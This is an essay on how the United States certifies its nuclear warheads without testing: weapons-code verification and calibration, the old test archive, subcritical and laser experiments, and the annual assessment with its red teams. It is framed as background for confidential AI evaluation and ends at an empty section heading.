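# Certifying nuclear weapons codes in secret without testing, and what it implies for confidential AI evaluation

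## From nuclear tests to calculation: the background

Stockpile stewardship is the programme under which the United States maintains its nuclear warheads and judges, without exploding any of them, whether they would work. The country last tested a nuclear weapon in 1992. Every year the directors of its three weapons laboratories send the government a written judgment on each type of warhead. They rely on computer simulation, records of old explosions, experiments that stop short of a nuclear detonation, and the opinion of experienced weapon scientists. Nearly all of that material is secret, so a citizen, an allied government or a university physicist has to decide whether to believe a technical claim without seeing the evidence for it. Outsiders have faced this problem with the weapons programme for more than thirty years, and people now face a similar one with the most capable AI models,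 some of which governments and companies test wholly or partly in confidence.

### What a nuclear test settled

The US government counts 1,054 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, 928 of them at its Nevada site, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). Martz (2014), in *Without Testing*, a lecture on his career at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, called testing "the world's biggest shortcut". Designers knew enough about their materials to build a device and make a fair guess at its performance, then buried it in the desert and set it off. They did not always find out why a device failed. Usually it worked, and they inferred that the parts must be working too, froze the design, and had the factories copy it as exactly as they could.

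A test had such authority because it ran every physical process at once, at full scale, including any that the designers had left out of their calculations. Seniority and eloquence had no effect on the result. *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describes a test as in some sense the ultimate "peer review" of a design. It adds that some results were "strikingly different" from the best predictions of the day. In those cases, the experts had made errors that more discussion among themselves might never have exposed.

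Testing also had limits. Each explosion destroyed the device whose reliability it demonstrated, so confidence in the rest of the stockpile always depended on a judgment that the other devices resembled it. Martz says that some Cold War designs, which were light and powerful but left little room for error, took up to a dozen tests. Still, a designer who distrusted a colleague's argument could hope for another test in Nevada to settle it.

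### The moratorium

Congress was already moving to end nuclear testing when the last American test, code-named Divider, took place on 23 September 1992. On 3 August, Senator Mark Hatfield of Oregon had proposed an amendment, printed in the Congressional Record. It barred tests until July 1993, then allowed up to fifteen over four fiscal years, mainly for warheads with newly installed safety features, and banned all underground tests after 30 September 1996. Senator Johnston of Louisiana replied that most American warheads still lacked those features. He read from a paper in which the Livermore laboratory said it could not improve them without testing, and he entered summaries of 32 nuclear weapons accidents into the record.

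Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who did fieldwork at Livermore in the 1980s, describes in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* how the measure became law. Hatfield attached it to a spending bill that also funded a particle accelerator in Texas, which President George H. W. Bush wanted to win in that year's election. Bush, who went on to lose the election, reluctantly signed the bill on 2 October.

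The ban has an exception, still in the U.S. Code's *Testing of nuclear weapons* section, that lifts it if a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after September 1996. India, Pakistan and North Korea have done so. The prohibition has so lapsed under its own terms, and the United States refrains from testing as a matter of policy.

That policy has looked less settled since October 2025, when President Trump ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, could not establish whether he meant explosions or missile flights, and found that later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not clarify this. The NNSA (2026), the agency in charge of the warheads, described a large underground blast in Nevada on 30 September 2026 as a chemical explosion meant to improve the detection of other countries' tests. The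 government had still not said clearly whether it would resume nuclear explosions, according to the Turkish daily Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*.

### The bargain of 1993

The 1992 law allowed fifteen more tests, but the United States carried out none of them. Gusterson traces the decision to a meeting in Washington on 17 and 18 May 1993. Hazel O'Leary, President Clinton's energy secretary, feared that the fifteen tests would become a way to continue testing permanently. She asked the laboratory directors to make their case, and they brought a full-size model of a weapon, sliced in half, to show her how one worked. They were dismayed to find that she had also invited three physicists who favoured a test ban: Ray Kidder, a veteran Livermore designer, Sidney Drell of Stanford, and Frank von Hippel of Princeton. Gusterson later interviewed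 ten people who attended. Their accounts differ, but all agree that the meeting went badly for the directors. On the second afternoon, one director offered to keep the stockpile reliable without tests if the laboratories received the same resources as before.

Congress wrote the programme into law the same year, and Clinton announced it publicly in 1995. Lawmakers were concerned first with preserving expertise. An earlier text of the U.S. Code's *Stockpile stewardship program* section requires the energy secretary to preserve the country's "core intellectual and technical competencies" in nuclear weapons, and does not mention doing without tests. Congress later added a second purpose, found in the current U.S. Code, of keeping the stockpile "safe, secure, and reliable" without underground testing.

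Worries about competence were reasonable. Martz recalls that designers had expected a warhead to serve for ten or perhaps twenty years before a newer one replaced it. But in 1989 the government halted work at Rocky Flats, the Colorado plant that made the plutonium cores, and over the next decade it closed more than half of the weapons complex, so the existing warheads would have to stay in service as they aged. The people who had seen tests would retire within a decade or two, and the laboratories needed their judgment to tell whether the new computer models were any good.

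The programme's budget started at about $4.5 billion a year and had grown to more than $8 billion when Gusterson wrote. So the institutions that had insisted on testing now had a large financial interest in the claim that they could manage without it. The claim may well be right, but an outsider has reason to ask who else has checked it.

### The laboratories and the parts of the programme

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, owns and funds the three laboratories. Los Alamos, founded in 1943, and Lawrence Livermore, founded in 1952, design the nuclear parts of warheads. Sandia, which split off from Los Alamos in 1949, engineers the rest.

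Sandia can still test much of what it makes, for example by flying a complete warhead with a mock nuclear package inside. The end of nuclear testing most affected the two design laboratories, which are each other's only real peers in the country. The National Academies committee found that they use different codes and physics models. Both laboratories tend to trust a result when their answers agree, and they look for the cause when the answers differ. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with security clearances that advises the government, provides a third kind of scrutiny. The committee did not count JASON's members as peers in the strict sense, because many work in other fields and could not have done the weapons work themselves.

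Stewardship starts with surveillance, for which the Navy and the Air Force send back several weapons of every type each year. Technicians examine most of them without damage and return them, but take a small fraction apart to look for ageing or manufacturing flaws. If something departs from specification and the designers think it might matter, the laboratory opens a "significant finding investigation". Martz counts 156 such investigations from 1995 to 2005. In 75 of them, the teams found no reason to expect any effect on safety, security or performance. The other 81 led to a changed part or to a limit on how the military could store or use the weapon, and 18 of these concerned nuclear components. The teams often struggled to establish what had changed, because the factories had not recorded everything about the weapons when they were new.

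Experiments supply measurements that the old designers never needed. Some use powerful X-rays to photograph a mock-up, with another metal in place of plutonium, as explosives crush it. Others, deep under the Nevada desert, use plutonium but stay "subcritical", meaning that they don't set off a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. The Congressional Research Service counted 34 subcritical experiments between the start of the moratorium and August 2025. The laboratories feed the results into computer models, and the Energy Department paid for some of the world's fastest computers to run them.

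The annual assessment of each warhead type combines these findings and also covers whether a nuclear test has become necessary. Before the laboratory directors sign it, teams from the rival laboratory and a "red team" with members from all three laboratories challenge the work. Certification is a separate act, in which a laboratory formally states that a warhead type meets its requirements.

Finally, life extension programmes refurbish warheads, replacing or modifying ageing parts so that the weapons can serve for another twenty to thirty years. Kidder, who had argued for ending tests, objected to this part of the plan, as did Richard Garwin, a physicist who has long advised the weapons programme. Kidder wanted the factories to replace old weapons with identical copies of proven designs, much as Russia does. A refurbished warhead may contain parts of a type never tested in a nuclear explosion,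 and each such change makes certification depend more on calculation.

### What a weapons code does, and how one checks it

A weapons code is a large computer program that simulates the physics of a nuclear weapon. It represents the weapon as millions of small cells, each with its own material and condition. It then moves forward in tiny time steps, using equations of physics and tables of measured material properties to calculate how each cell changes. Martz describes this as the reverse of the old method, in which designers exploded the whole device and inferred that the parts worked. Now they study the parts and calculate how the whole device would behave. His colleague Jas Mercer-Smith used to say that stewardship was nuclear testing in a computer, and that it was very hard on the computer. In the mid-1990s, one complete calculation at the detail designers wanted would have taken years.

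Engineers check such programs in several ways that are easy to confuse. Suppose, for example, that an engineer writes a program to predict how far a bridge deck sags under traffic.

Verification means checking that the program solves its equations correctly. The engineer runs it on a simple beam and checks the result against the exact answer given in textbooks. This tests the mathematics and the programming without using any data from the real bridge.

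Validation means comparing the output with measurements of the real thing. The engineer parks a 20-tonne lorry at mid-span. The program predicts a sag of 8 millimetres, and the gauge shows 10.

Calibration means adjusting the program until it reproduces known measurements. The engineer lowers the assumed stiffness of the deck by a fifth, which raises the prediction to the measured 10 millimetres. The model now predicts 15 millimetres for a 30-tonne lorry in the same place, and the measurement matches, so the model appears accurate.

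But suppose the deck was as stiff as the engineer first assumed, and the missing 2 millimetres came from a worn bearing at one end, which sinks under load. Both explanations predict the same deflection at mid-span for any lorry, so no number of further trials there would reveal that the engineer had chosen the wrong one. With the 20-tonne lorry parked directly over the worn bearing, however, the deck drops by 8 millimetres there, while the calibrated model predicts almost no movement.

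Weapon scientists "baseline" a warhead by building a simulation that can reproduce the weapon's test history to the accuracy they need, as a National Academies committee defines the term. If they adjust parameters to get that match, they have used the old tests for calibration, so agreement with those tests is weak evidence that the simulation is valid. Designers cannot order a new nuclear test of a warhead with aged or replaced parts, so they have to look for the effects of those changes in old records and partial experiments.

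### What secrecy takes away

American law puts information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons in a separate category called Restricted Data, which is secret from the moment it is created unless the government releases it. Access requires both a clearance and a need to know. A clearance is the government's decision, after a background investigation, to trust someone with secrets of a given level. Need-to-know means that the person's present task requires the particular information, so a cleared physicist at Los Alamos has no general right to browse the codes or the test archive. Officials can grant clearances quickly when they want to, as they did for von Hippel, who got his for the 1993 meeting in a single day. All the members of the National Academies committee also held clearances, and they did part of their work in closed session.

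Secrecy removes many of the checks that ordinary science relies on. In an open field, anyone who doubts a result can try to repeat it, but nobody outside the weapons programme has the codes, the test data or the plutonium. Outside critics can dispute a conclusion but cannot identify the faulty step. An insider who finds that step cannot publish it without official permission, so researchers elsewhere who might have recognised the mistake from another problem never see it.

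The laboratories try to make up for this with extensive internal criticism. According to the National Academies committee, each takes part in about 800 reviews of weapons work a year, roughly half of them entirely in-house. Because Livermore and Los Alamos have separate codes, each gives the other something like replication. However, the committee relayed a concern that staff moving between the two laboratories and increasing code sharing could erode that independence.

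Cleared insiders can thus inspect the evidence for a claim about the stockpile, while outsiders can inspect only the process, including who reviewed the work, how often, with what powers, and whether anyone ever found anything wrong. From Martz's tally of investigations, an outsider can see that the laboratories found 81 problems that called for action, which suggests that they do look, but only an insider can judge whether they were right to dismiss the other 75. An argument that properly convinces one group may therefore give the other little reason to believe the claim.

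Four questions help to compare the cases in which people have relied on secret technical judgments, in weapons and in AI:

1. Who checks the claim, and do they depend on the people who made it for their pay, their data or their tools?
2. What may the checkers see? A summary, the full results and the working code allow very different kinds of criticism.
3. What can reality contradict them with? There may be a measurement that could come out against everyone in the room, or only further opinion.
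4. What happens when a checker dissents? The objection may reach someone with the power to act on it, or it may stay in a file.

O'Leary's meeting does well on most of these questions. Of the three physicists, only Kidder answered to one of the directors. He worked at Livermore, but had already disagreed with the laboratory in a report to Congress. All three had clearances, and they argued in front of the official who had to advise the president. The meeting offered almost nothing on the third question, because the directors were promising that a programme that did not yet exist would one day replace nuclear tests, and no experiment available in May 1993 could have shown whether they were right.

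## Checking the codes against old tests and new experiments

The directors' 1993 promise depended on weapons codes that designers were used to correcting after each test explosion. Without nuclear tests, the laboratories can still check a code in three ways, each of which catches only some errors. They can run it on problems that mathematicians have already solved, compare its results with records of the old tests, and compare them with new experiments that reproduce one part of what happens in a weapon.

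### Problems with known answers

Verification comes first, because comparing a code's results with measurements means little if the code calculates them incorrectly. The equations for a whole weapon have no known exact solution, but exact solutions exist for a few simple cases. One describes the blast wave from energy released at a single point in a uniform gas. Another, named after Ray Kidder, the Livermore physicist who attended O'Leary's meeting, describes a ball of gas squeezed smoothly from all sides. Programmers run the code on these cases and measure how much its answers differ from the exact ones.

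They then repeat the run with smaller cells. On a smooth problem, the error E should shrink according to E ≈ C × hᵖ, where h is the width of a cell, C is a constant and p depends on the numerical method. If p is 2, halving the cell width should cut an error of 4 per cent to 1 per cent. If the error only falls to 2 per cent, the programmers have probably made a mistake, even though the answer looks nearly right.

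These exercises can't show whether the equations leave something out. Each exact solution also covers only one or two physical processes in a simple shape, while a weapons code has to simulate many at once in an object with joints and manufacturing flaws. A code could pass every test problem and still contain a mistake in how it passes energy from one process to another.

### What the old tests recorded

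Only the test archive contains measurements of whole nuclear explosions. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reports that scientists still use data from the Nevada tests to validate and improve their models. The records are mostly oscilloscope traces, film, chemical samples and written notes.

Miller (2025) explains in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* that designers learned less from each explosion than one might expect. George Miller designed weapons at Livermore, was responsible for more than a dozen nuclear tests and later directed the laboratory. He writes that it is very hard to get information out of an exploding weapon, so instruments captured only overall quantities and a few gross features. Designers had to infer even the yield, the total energy released. They rarely saw why a device had worked, and filled in the details with computer simulations and non-nuclear experiments.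 So when scientists check newer codes against these tests, they rely on an understanding of the tests that the older codes helped to produce.

A fair comparison also has to allow for the instruments, because a detector, its cables and an oscilloscope all alter a signal. Analysts now take the radiation that the code predicts, calculate what those instruments would have done to it, and compare the resulting trace with the one on the old film. This keeps them from blaming the code for a distortion in the cable. However, two different accounts of what happened inside the device can still produce the same trace outside it.

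### Tuning and prediction

During the testing years, designers made up for physics they did not understand by adjusting their codes. Robert Webster, then associate director for weapons physics at Los Alamos, told a policy workshop that designers "tuned" their models to match test results, and his slides call the adjustable parameters "knobs" (Webster 2012, *Stockpile Stewardship at Los Alamos*). A tuned code could predict the performance of similar weapons, but designers needed more tests for a different type of weapon or different conditions.

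Miller adds that the knobs often needed different settings for different tests within one family of designs. A knob that represents a real property of nature should need only one setting. If its best setting changes from test to test, it is probably compensating for something missing from the equations.

Miller also recalls that in 1974 he joined a group working on part of the B77 bomb, which involved new concepts that the available design tools could not handle. The device did not perform as expected. Miller took over the group, and in about four months it developed, built and tested a completely different design, which worked.

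A good match to past data can mislead. In an invented example, an experimenter hangs ten weights, from 1 to 10 kilograms in 1-kilogram steps, on a spring that stretches exactly 1 centimetre per kilogram. She records nine stretches correctly but writes down the sixth as 6.1 centimetres instead of 6.

She first fits the readings with a curve that has ten adjustable coefficients:

y = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + a₉x⁹

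A curve with ten coefficients can pass through any ten readings, so the fitted curve matches them all exactly, including the wrong one. For an eleventh weight of 11 kilograms, it predicts a stretch of 36.2 centimetres, but the spring stretches only 11. A one-millimetre error in one reading has led to an error 252 times as large in the prediction.

She then tries a straight line through zero, adjusting only its slope. The line fits the first ten readings less well, missing the sixth by almost a millimetre, but it predicts 11.02 centimetres for the eleventh weight. Even this line is reliable only while the spring behaves as before. If the metal starts to give way just above 10 kilograms and the spring stretches 14 centimetres under the eleventh weight, the line fails too, and she could not have foreseen this from the first ten readings.

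A weapons code is far less flexible than the ten-coefficient curve, because established physics fixes most of its equations. But outsiders don't know how many adjustable parameters it has or how many tests the designers used to set them, and how strongly a match supports the code depends on both.

How much a match should raise confidence in a model depends on how often a wrong model would have matched as well. Suppose tuning lets a wrong model match an old test 95 times in 100, while a right model matches 99 times. A match should then raise a person's confidence in the model from 50 per cent to only about 51 per cent. Now suppose the designers write down a prediction before an experiment, and the result would fall in the stated range 90 times in 100 if the model were right but only 20 times if it were wrong. A successful prediction should raise the same person's confidence from 50 per cent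 to about 82 per cent.

The archive also allows an intermediate check, in which designers set the knobs using some of the tests, then calculate the others without changing the settings. Miller reports that the laboratories have moved toward this and now compare a simulation with all the tests in a broad category of designs at once, often without significantly changing the calibration, though he concedes that no single approach yet reproduces the whole archive. Designers have less room to hide a fault when a single setting has to match more tests. But they already know how every old test came out, so they can keep revising a model until it agrees, which they cannot do with an experiment that has not happened yet.

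### The condition of the archive

All of this assumes that the old records are right. In 2008 Dimitri Kusnezov, who directed research for the NNSA's weapons programmes, asked whether the design laboratories were making full use of their test data. A committee of the National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academies, answered in a letter report (National Academies, 2009). The committee had spent two and a half days at Los Alamos, and three of its members had visited Livermore.

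Overall, the committee found that the laboratories made "appropriate, judicious use" of the data and struck a reasonable balance between the archive and their other work. It also explained that the laboratories need the archive because codes model some physics poorly and leave some out altogether. Scientists can estimate the resulting error only by comparing the codes with data.

Scientists who re-analysed old tests had found errors in the reported measurements, the original analysis and the computer models. Some of these discoveries resolved long-standing disagreements between a model and a test. A designer who had tuned a code to match a faulty record would have built the mistake into the code, as the experimenter did with her 6.1 centimetres. The laboratories had no formal system for corrections. Staff put erratum sheets in with the original documents, and the committee worried that later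 users would miss them.

Los Alamos and Livermore also differed systematically in how they calculated the yield of old tests from radioactive residues. The laboratories were trying to resolve this when the committee wrote. Until then, a simulation could match a test's yield as calculated by one laboratory but not by the other.

Some designers' notebooks had gone missing, and some records were kept in individuals' safes. The committee found no systematic plan for keeping copies at another site. Records of the earliest tests were the least complete, although those tests were more likely to include the failures and anomalies that show where a code breaks down. The people who could fill the gaps from memory were retiring, and the number of radiochemists had fallen sharply.

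Jas Mercer-Smith, the Los Alamos designer whom Martz quotes on testing in a computer, was compiling a catalogue of several hundred tests to preserve some of this knowledge. He wanted new designers to be able to find the "near neighbours" of a weapon they were studying. The committee praised the work and asked what makes a test "near". A test may count as near because its device resembled a stockpile weapon, or because the test showed that the device was sensitive to some phenomenon, as the stockpile weapon might also be. A search only for similar devices could miss the test that would reveal a problem.

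The committee's sharpest warning was that scientists had little incentive to publish their re-analyses in peer-reviewed journals, which it thought could seriously compromise the "technical validity and integrity" of stewardship. A designer who later finds only the corrected number in a database cannot tell why someone changed it.

The committee aimed only for a broad overview, based on what laboratory staff presented during those two visits. It heard nothing, for instance, about how the laboratories divided their effort between older and recent tests. The committee did no independent re-analysis, so its praise reflects only the impressions of experienced visitors. The faults deserve more weight than the praise, because the staff themselves described them and had little reason to exaggerate.

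### Experiments on one part at a time

Even a perfect archive would not show how aged or replacement parts behave, and Webster warns in one slide that past tests may not answer many of today's questions. To answer those questions, the laboratories use experiments that each reproduce one phase of a weapon's operation.

The first phase, in which explosives compress metal before any nuclear energy is released, is the easiest to reproduce. At the Dual-Axis Radiographic Hydrodynamic Test facility (DARHT) at Los Alamos, scientists X-ray a full-scale mock-up from two directions as it implodes. The mock-up contains a substitute for plutonium. They call the test hydrodynamic because metal under such pressure flows like a liquid. The images can reveal errors in a code's predictions of the shape or timing of the motion, but not whether plutonium would have moved the same way as its substitute. They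 also provide no data on the nuclear phases that follow.

Subcritical experiments use plutonium itself, but only in small amounts. The Nevada National Security Sites' *NNSA successfully executes subcritical experiment at NNSS' PULSE facility* reports that the NNSA carries them out at PULSE, its underground laboratory in Nevada, and that Livermore is a partner in a multi-year series there called Nimble. A result can show that a code models shocked plutonium incorrectly, but the reduced scale leaves open how far the result applies at full size.

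JASON examined plans for scaled-down plutonium implosions in *Hydrodynamic and Nuclear Experiments* (2011), a secret study that the National Nuclear Security Administration later released with deletions. It concluded that the experiments would test how well the laboratories could predict the implosion's overall motion. But the instruments then planned could not measure plutonium's properties accurately enough to decide between competing models of the material, so a wrong model could pass. JASON wanted priority for simpler experiments that measure one property at a time, and found that the laboratories' plan for these was several years behind schedule. *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016) reported that data were still incomplete on how aged plutonium behaves when driven by explosives. Victor Reis had led the design of the stewardship programme at the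 Energy Department, so he was unlikely to exaggerate its gaps.

Physicists use other machines to study the nuclear phases. The Z machine at Sandia sends an enormous pulse of electric current into a small target. The National Ignition Facility at Livermore, which achieved fusion ignition in 2022, aims 192 laser beams at a target inside a cylinder the size of a pencil eraser, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025). Experiments on both machines examine how intense radiation and very hot matter affect each other. Miller says the laser experiments have improved models of materials at the temperatures and pressures of a nuclear explosion in ways that the instruments at underground tests could not. In its account of work in 2025, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *National Ignition Facility* (2026) reports a new ability to measure the temperature of plutonium under extreme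 pressure.

Laser experiments can show that a code uses a wrong table of material properties or mishandles the flow of radiation. But the targets are tiny, and Webster called it "a huge challenge" to apply data from a laser capsule to a weapon. Scientists need a large calculation to account for the difference in size, so their conclusion about the weapon depends partly on the kind of code they set out to check.

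These experiments at least allow predictions to be made before the results are known. *Cracking the Fusion Code(s)* (2025), an article in Livermore's own magazine, *Science & Technology Review*, reports that a Livermore fusion code gave a range for the energy output before the ignition shot of December 2022, and that the result fell within it.

Computing has grown faster than any of the experimental programmes. In 1993 the planners wanted machines 10,000 times as fast as the best then available within ten years, according to Reis and colleagues, and set a goal of 100 trillion operations a second. El Capitan, the supercomputer now at Livermore, performs more than 2 quintillion, about 20,000 times the goal. The extra power lets designers use smaller cells, work in three dimensions and include physics they always knew mattered but lacked the computing power to calculate. It also reduces the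 numerical errors that verification is meant to detect. But it does not supply missing measurements or physics that nobody has thought of.

The Department of Energy (2015) claimed in an anniversary brochure that stewardship had given more detailed knowledge than nuclear testing could have. That is plausible for the separate phases. But the United States now conducts no experiment that runs the whole sequence, so the evidence about how the phases work together still comes from the old tests, which designers have also used to tune the codes. Miller accepts a limit of this kind. He considers the approach valid as long as any change to a weapon stays well grounded in the test record and the design keeps a sufficient margin, or distance from the point of failure.

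### The energy balance problem

The laboratories' best-known claim to have replaced an adjustable parameter with physics concerns a puzzle called "energy balance". According to an account Miller quotes, scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory noticed it in the 1960s, when they developed their first two-dimensional codes for radiation and moving matter. For decades, whenever they applied these codes to tests, the tests appeared to violate the conservation of energy. The discrepancy became more pressing after 1992, because designers could no longer use new test data to validate their codes. Livermore says it found the answer through better theory, simulation and experiments. In a press kit, the laboratory claimed the first three-dimensional quantitative model of energy balance in an exploding weapon.

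In 2009 the Energy Department gave an Ernest Orlando Lawrence Award, one of its main scientific prizes, to Omar Hurricane, who had led a Livermore team working on a weapons anomaly. The department's citation, *Omar Hurricane, 2009*, credits him with leadership "to advance understanding in a longstanding nuclear weapons physics anomaly". Neither the citation nor Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's announcement, *Omar Hurricane wins E.O. Lawrence Award*, uses the name "energy balance". But the announcement describes a problem that Miller had worked on nearly thirty years earlier and that scientists had long failed to explain physically, so the anomaly is very probably energy balance. When Steven Chu, the energy secretary and a Nobel laureate in physics, telephoned with the news and asked what the work was about, Hurricane had to reply that he could not discuss it on the phone.

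The existence of the anomaly is the easiest part for an outsider to believe, because a weapons laboratory has no obvious reason to invent a story in which its codes disagreed for decades with a principle every physics student learns. Throughout those decades, designers developed successful weapons with tuned codes that could not account for the energy in the designers' own tests. A history of successful weapons is therefore poor evidence that the codes used to design them had the physics right.

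The public evidence for a solution is weaker. Miller, who nominated Hurricane for the award, was by then Livermore's director and had started some of the earlier work on the problem. Bruce Goodwin, who praised the new model as predictive "across a wide range of stockpile regimes", was the senior manager responsible for the laboratory's weapons work. The department that gave the prize owns the laboratory. These people could see the evidence, but all of them stood to gain from a success. The citation's phrase "advance understanding" also does not mean that anyone had solved the problem.

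Los Alamos provides some reassurance because its scientists could use their own codes to show officials that a claim was unfounded, though outsiders might never hear of it.

Hurricane offered a good standard for judging the work when he compared it to understanding gravity. He said that people can claim to have solved that problem only if they have realised that gravity holds the planets in orbit, built the mathematics that predicts the orbits, and checked the predictions against observation. His team did conduct experiments to validate its theories. An outsider would want to know whether the team fixed the model's settings before those experiments, whether the model then matched old tests not used to build it, with the same settings, and whether Los Alamos reached the same result with its own code. Answering yes or no to each question would probably disclose little about how a weapon works.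 The announcement, the press kit and Miller's paper do not include these answers.

Miller says overconfidence is the main risk for the laboratories. He recommends that outside reviewers with access to the classified data extensively review the basis for confidence in the stockpile. He says the last such review was in 1999, ten years before Hurricane's award.

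## The annual assessment: rival laboratories and red teams

The outside review that Miller recommends would be occasional. The regular check on the laboratories comes from the rival teams and red teams of the annual assessment. Their members know the subject and are allowed to see the evidence, but nearly all of them also work for the weapons programme.

### A narrow question

The assessment began as part of a political bargain over a test ban. *The Annual Assessment Reporting Process* (Shalles, 2020), written at Los Alamos, traces it to 11 August 1995, when President Clinton announced that he would seek a comprehensive test ban treaty and attached six conditions. One was that he would be prepared to leave the treaty and resume testing if the secretaries of defence and energy told him they could no longer certify a critical weapon type with high confidence. The laboratory directors would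 be among those advising the secretaries. In the same statement, Clinton ordered a yearly report on the condition of the weapons.

Congress later created a panel to judge this process, and John Foster, a former director of Livermore, chaired it. In its third report, the Panel to Assess the Reliability, Safety, and Security of the United States Nuclear Stockpile (2002), usually known as the Foster Panel, complained that the assessment "focuses on a narrow question", which was whether a technical problem made a return to nuclear testing necessary. A director could truthfully answer no even though, as the panel found, inspections had fallen behind schedule and the factories lacked the means to make some replacement parts.

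The panel judged the process good enough for the short run, because the warheads had gone through nuclear tests before the moratorium and experienced people still looked after them. It expected ageing and modifications to eventually make the old tests irrelevant to a given weapon, but admitted that it did not know when. It also pointed out that new conventional munitions had often proved less reliable in combat than expected, even after extensive testing.

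The panel wanted each laboratory to have a red team that would ask "what might fail in the stockpile?" and offer the director technical alternatives. It also called for better-documented reviews between laboratories and stronger incentives to look for failures. More contentiously, it favoured exploring new weapon concepts and being ready to test within three months to a year, and a broader assessment would have given the directors a yearly opportunity to ask for such things. But its complaint holds whatever one thinks of those plans. If a yes could end a treaty, a director has good reason to look for another way to handle a problem, and the president learns little from a bare no about how much trouble the laboratory had in reaching it.

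### What the law requires

Congress put the assessment into law in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2003 and has amended it several times. The requirements are in the U.S. Code's *Annual assessments and reports to the President and Congress regarding the condition* section, long numbered 50 U.S.C. 2525 and apparently now 10 U.S.C. 6117. The heads of the three laboratories and the commander of US Strategic Command, which is in charge of nuclear forces, must each assess the weapon types for which they are directly responsible.

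Each laboratory head must use at least one red team, which must include experts from both of the other laboratories. The team reviews and challenges the laboratory's assessment, then reports its findings to that laboratory's head. The law does not stop a laboratory from putting its own staff on the team, and Los Alamos does so.

The law also provides for "dual validation teams", made up of weapons experts from the design laboratory that does not have lead responsibility for the warhead. These teams must have access to all surveillance and underground test data for every weapon in the stockpile. They must use the relevant data to do their own calculations and pursue their own experiments. Few outside auditors in any field have such broad rights. But the law only permits the head of the NNSA to establish these teams, whereas red teams are compulsory.

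By law, each letter must now state whether any underground nuclear test is necessary to resolve a problem. If so, it must name the test and explain why no alternative would be enough. The letter must also identify tests that are unnecessary but might have value, and say how ready the country is to carry out the tests it names.

The laboratory heads must also comment on whether their scientific tools and the factories' methods are adequate. They must summarise the dual validation team's results, any significant finding investigations active during the year, and the red team's findings, which they must also discuss. The commander must consider whether another type of weapon could do the job of a deficient one. Much of this answers the Foster Panel's complaint.

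### One cycle, from January to the following March

Shalles describes the annual cycle for the W76, a Los Alamos warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The NNSA starts the cycle in January with a letter that sets the minimum contents of each report and a schedule of who must deliver what. The warhead's programme manager at Los Alamos then updates the W76 report with a counterpart at Sandia.

The laboratories begin each warhead's annual assessment with the latest surveillance results and any open investigations. They add recent calculations and experiments, and compare the warhead's condition with the military's requirements for its performance and the environments it must survive. The report ends with a statement on whether the laboratories need a nuclear test to keep the warhead certified.

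Shalles notes that these reports contain no original information and that nobody performs calculations or experiments just for them. The annual assessment therefore summarizes continuing work. If nobody has examined some part of the warhead that year, writing the report will not in itself reveal a fault there.

The draft goes to specialists and managers inside Los Alamos in mid-March. In late April it goes to the NNSA, Livermore, Sandia and the joint military and civilian group that manages the warhead. The laboratories issue the final version at the end of July, after another round of review that month.

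Meanwhile, a team at Livermore separately assesses the W76. It gives a preliminary report to the Los Alamos technical staff in April and to the deputy director for weapons in July, then briefs the Los Alamos director in August. The designers therefore hear Livermore's criticisms about four months before their director does, which gives them time to correct misunderstandings and to prepare a defence.

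The director formally appoints the red team in February. Its members read the draft reports, interview managers and staff, sit in on briefings to the director, and deliver a written report in August.

The director signs the assessment letter by 30 September, two months before the legal deadline. Livermore's written reports don't follow until December, so the director relies on Livermore's briefings and preliminary papers, and the red team finishes its report before Livermore's final one is ready.

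Strategic Command conducts its own review in parallel. Each June it holds a meeting where the laboratories, the Navy, the Air Force and the NNSA present their views. A group of retired civilian and military weapons experts advises the commander, who signs a separate letter by 1 December. The National Academies committee that reported in 2015 thought this review lacked the technical depth of true peer review but had identified areas where the laboratories needed to do more research or surveillance.

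The secretaries of energy and defence then send the president a joint report by 1 February, with all the letters attached. The president has until 15 March to forward everything to Congress. If he misses that date, the laboratory heads and the commander must brief the congressional defence committees themselves by the end of the month.

Wallace (2018), then director of Los Alamos, says in *Developing the Annual Assessment* that nobody can change the specifics of the letter once it leaves the laboratory. By law, the secretaries may add comments but must pass on the letters unaltered. This protects a director who reports bad news against officials who would rather not hear it.

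The red team has less protection. Its report goes to the director, whose letter includes only a summary of it, and the law gives the team no separate way to reach the president or Congress. A director who played down an objection would know that experts from two other laboratories had seen the original, which probably discourages directors from doing this. Outsiders could not tell if it happened, because the president and Congress receive all these documents only in classified form.

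### How the independent teams began

The idea of having a second laboratory reassess a whole weapon predates the 2003 law. In 1996 and 1997, two teams separately examined the W76 warhead in a programme called dual revalidation, one from Los Alamos and Sandia's main site in Albuquerque, the other from Livermore and Sandia's Californian branch. Each reviewed the warhead's design, test history and surveillance record. The National Academies committee described this as the first intensive peer review of a weapon after the moratorium. Smaller, less formal reviews, considered less cumbersome, replaced the programme after the W76.

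In 2008 the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore, together with the NNSA, revived the idea as the Independent Nuclear Weapons Assessment Process. Congress authorised it in the defence act for fiscal 2010, which referred to "dual validation teams". The laboratories came to call them Independent Nuclear Weapons Assessment Teams. By 2020, Livermore had four such teams covering the four Los Alamos weapon types.

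The new process is narrower than dual revalidation. It concentrates on nuclear performance, though the teams may also examine matters such as materials and engineering. According to the committee, the teams assess issues that the responsible director has specified. The director whose laboratory is under review therefore chooses at least some of the questions, and these may leave out a problem that nobody there has thought of.

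The other laboratory's team builds its own simulation of the warhead and runs it with its own codes. The director then asks the original designers to respond and takes both views into account in the letter. No funding depends on the outcome. Current and former directors told the committee that the process works because it has "no winner and no loser", and the committee agreed that low stakes make the two teams more willing to share what they know. The committee also saw a practical benefit in having a working model at a second laboratory in case a problem appears in the warhead.

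### The 2015 study

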